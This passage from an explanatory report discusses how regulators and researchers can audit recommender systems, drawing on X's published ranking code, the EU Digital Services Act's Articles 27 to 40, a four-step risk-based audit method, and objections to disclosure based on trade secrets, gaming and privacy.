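These findings apply only to the 2025 code. Bekavac and Mayer didn't audit the repository that X opened in January 2026, so the weights released in August don't disprove their results, although they address the same kind of gap. Bekavac and Mayer also couldn't determine which parts of the published code X was running.

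### Code, values, models and logs

The button in the video app makes it easier to see what each kind of access adds.

| Question about "not interested" | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Can a press affect the score, and by what route? | Code |
| Is that route switched on, and how heavily does a press count? | The production settings |
| How does the policy respond to a press from this kind of user? | The trained model and realistic inputs |
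| Why did the model learn to respond that way? | The training data, reward and horizon |
| Did yesterday's press change tonight's recommendation? | The logged request and the other records needed for a replay |

Published code is good evidence that a piece of information can affect recommendations, but weaker evidence that it can't. For example, Grok's labels for posts on X include political leaning. A comment in X's code says that this label doesn't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter, scoring factor or model input in the release that used it. But the system can count how many left-wing and right-wing posts it shows each user, and services outside the release could read those counts.

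For a reinforcement learning recommender, the auditor would also look for the reward formula and the discount factor γ. The code might contain both, but it would show little about what the policy had learned. Two companies could run identical code on different users' data and get policies that respond to the same button press in opposite ways.

She also needs to know that the published code is the code in use. The simplest check is to replay a sample of logged feeds with nothing changed. The third-party checks that Musk promised in July could include such a replay, provided the reviewers choose the sample themselves.

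### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives regulators and some researchers a right to information that platforms wouldn't otherwise publish. Its strictest duties apply to very large online platforms, those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The table compares its main provisions on recommenders with the five kinds of reason: the input with the most weight, the smallest change to the user's history, the decisive component, the higher expected future reward and the objective.

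| Article | Duty | Reasons it could yield |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Platforms describe their recommenders' main parameters in plain language, along with any options for changing them | The objective in outline, and the inputs that usually matter most |
| 34 and 35 | Very large platforms assess the risks their services create, including through recommender design, and reduce them | The objective, and possibly expected future reward if the risk concerns compulsive use |
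| 37 | An independent auditor checks a very large platform's compliance every year, at the platform's expense | Any of the five in principle, but the auditor's task is to judge compliance |
| 38 | Very large platforms offer at least one recommender option that isn't based on profiling | None directly |
| 40(3) | Regulators can require an explanation of a recommender's design and logic | The objective, and the components that could be decisive |
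| 40(4) | Vetted researchers can get non-public data they need to study risks to society | All five, if they get the logs and a way to run the models |

Article 27 comes closest to giving ordinary users a reason. It requires a description of the recommender that includes the most significant criteria and explains their relative importance. But the description covers the recommender in general, so the user of the video app can't learn from it why she got the bread clip. A statement such as "We consider what you watch and when" would apply to almost every other clip as well.

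General descriptions can also omit how heavily a recommender weights each signal. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) gives the example of Facebook, which added emoji reactions in 2016 and then counted each one five times as heavily as a like. Critics blamed the change for spreading misinformation and violent content. Facebook later reversed it, but a statement that the feed "takes your reactions into account" would have been accurate both before and after the reversal.

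China's rules on algorithms require companies to file descriptions of their systems with the government, but these filings may contain little useful information. Mehta and colleagues cite an analysis of a partly public filing about the "hot search" list on Weibo, a Chinese social network, which concluded that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed what the filing contained.

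Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets an auditor compare a user's feed with and without profiling. If the feed hardly changes when profiling is turned off, the user's history probably had little effect on it. Even a complete change doesn't show which events in that history mattered. The comparison is also imperfect because the platform may use a different pipeline for the version without profiling.

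Article 40 offers much more, though neither part gives researchers a right to inspect everything. The Act doesn't mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer point out that nothing in Article 40(4) excludes it. Researchers have to connect their request to a systemic risk, such as harm to public health or elections. One person's complaint about cooking clips wouldn't qualify, but a pattern of ignored requests from people trying to avoid gambling or self-harm content might.

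A code audit can make these requests more precise. Bekavac and Mayer would ask X for the scores of matched posts with and without the blue checkmark, and for the settings that depend on whether a user pays. For evergreen posts, they would ask for the selection criteria and a sample of the results. They also argue that if X uses these extra routes, the selection would plausibly count as a main parameter, which Article 27 requires X to disclose.

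In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act for three breaches, which concerned the misleading design of its blue checkmark, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. None concerned how X ranks posts, but the best evidence about ranking depends on researchers' access to data. The Commission has since opened a formal investigation into the risks of Grok in the EU.

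### From a risk to a test

The Act names broad risks but doesn't give auditors a detailed method for testing a recommender. Meßmer and Degeling warned early on that this could lead to "audit-washing", in which a platform uses a weak audit to make its practices look legitimate. They proposed a four-step audit.

First, the auditors study the platform and decide who should take part, including people the system may harm. Second, they turn a broad risk into specific scenarios and choose the most important. Third, they choose how to measure each scenario, which could be through code inspection, automated tests or surveys. Fourth, they publish the results in enough detail for others to repeat the work, and recommend changes.

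A scenario names the people affected, the harm, the part of the platform involved and the wider effect. In one of Meßmer and Degeling's examples, a young adult in a personal crisis sees too much content about self-harm in a social media feed, which could worsen mental health among young adults more widely.

For the video app, a scenario might involve people trying to stop gambling. They press "not interested" on betting clips, but the feed keeps showing them more, and some start gambling again. The auditors could measure betting's share of the feed in the week after a press and compare it with the share for matched accounts that skipped the same clips. They could repeat the test after the platform changed its system, to see whether the change worked.

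This method makes a vague duty testable and lets auditors compare platforms. It doesn't by itself identify the reason for a harmful recommendation, so auditors would still need access to the system to find the reason. Auditors can also miss harms that nobody thought to turn into a scenario, which is a good reason to include affected people in the first step.

An Article 37 audit could use the same approach, but an auditor could also just confirm that a platform's terms list some main parameters, without testing whether those parameters explain its recommendations. The platform pays for the audit, so regulators need enough expertise to judge whether the tests were serious.

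### Objections to disclosure

Platforms treat ranking logic, weights and experiments as trade secrets, and a competitor might well learn from them. This is a reasonable objection to publishing everything, but a weaker one to giving access to regulators and vetted researchers, who work under formal controls. The Act also lets a platform ask to amend a researcher's request if access would seriously threaten its security or trade secrets. But Bekavac and Mayer note that outsiders can't judge whether an omission is justified when they can't see what is missing.

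X's decisions weaken the case for secrecy. In January 2026, it withheld its ranking weights "for security reasons", as Engadget reported. Seven months later, it published the weights it was using. X may have found a safe way to do so or accepted the risk, but its security reasons did not prevent publication permanently.

A second objection is that people will exploit what they learn. If a platform published its exact rules for detecting spam, coordinated groups could design posts to avoid them. Publishing ranking weights carries some risk too, because creators will ask for whatever reaction counts most. But creators try to game feeds even when they know very little about how they work. After the January release, one advice thread on X got more than 350,000 views, although Thickstun said the code couldn't support such conclusions.

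The risk that disclosure will help people game a recommender depends on what the platform discloses. X's weights apply to the predicted chance that a particular user will react, so a creator can't raise her post's score simply by copying its link a thousand times. If a video app disclosed that it ignores "not interested", the disclosure would mainly help users who had been pressing the button without effect, and it is hard to see how a spammer would benefit.

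Privacy is the strongest objection to sharing logs. A viewing history can reveal someone's health, politics or sexuality, even without a name attached. According to the MovieLens report, the site's first model was trained on 2.8 million ratings from an older service called EachMovie. That dataset is no longer available because of privacy concerns, so nobody can use it to check how the model behaved.

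Vetted researchers can study small samples of a platform's logs in a secure environment, and users can agree to let an auditor replay their requests. However, a small sample can miss rare harms, and volunteers may differ from other users. A platform that cites privacy to withhold its logs can still disclose the discount factor γ, the reward formula, the ranking weights and the list of discarded signals, because none of these contain anyone's viewing history.
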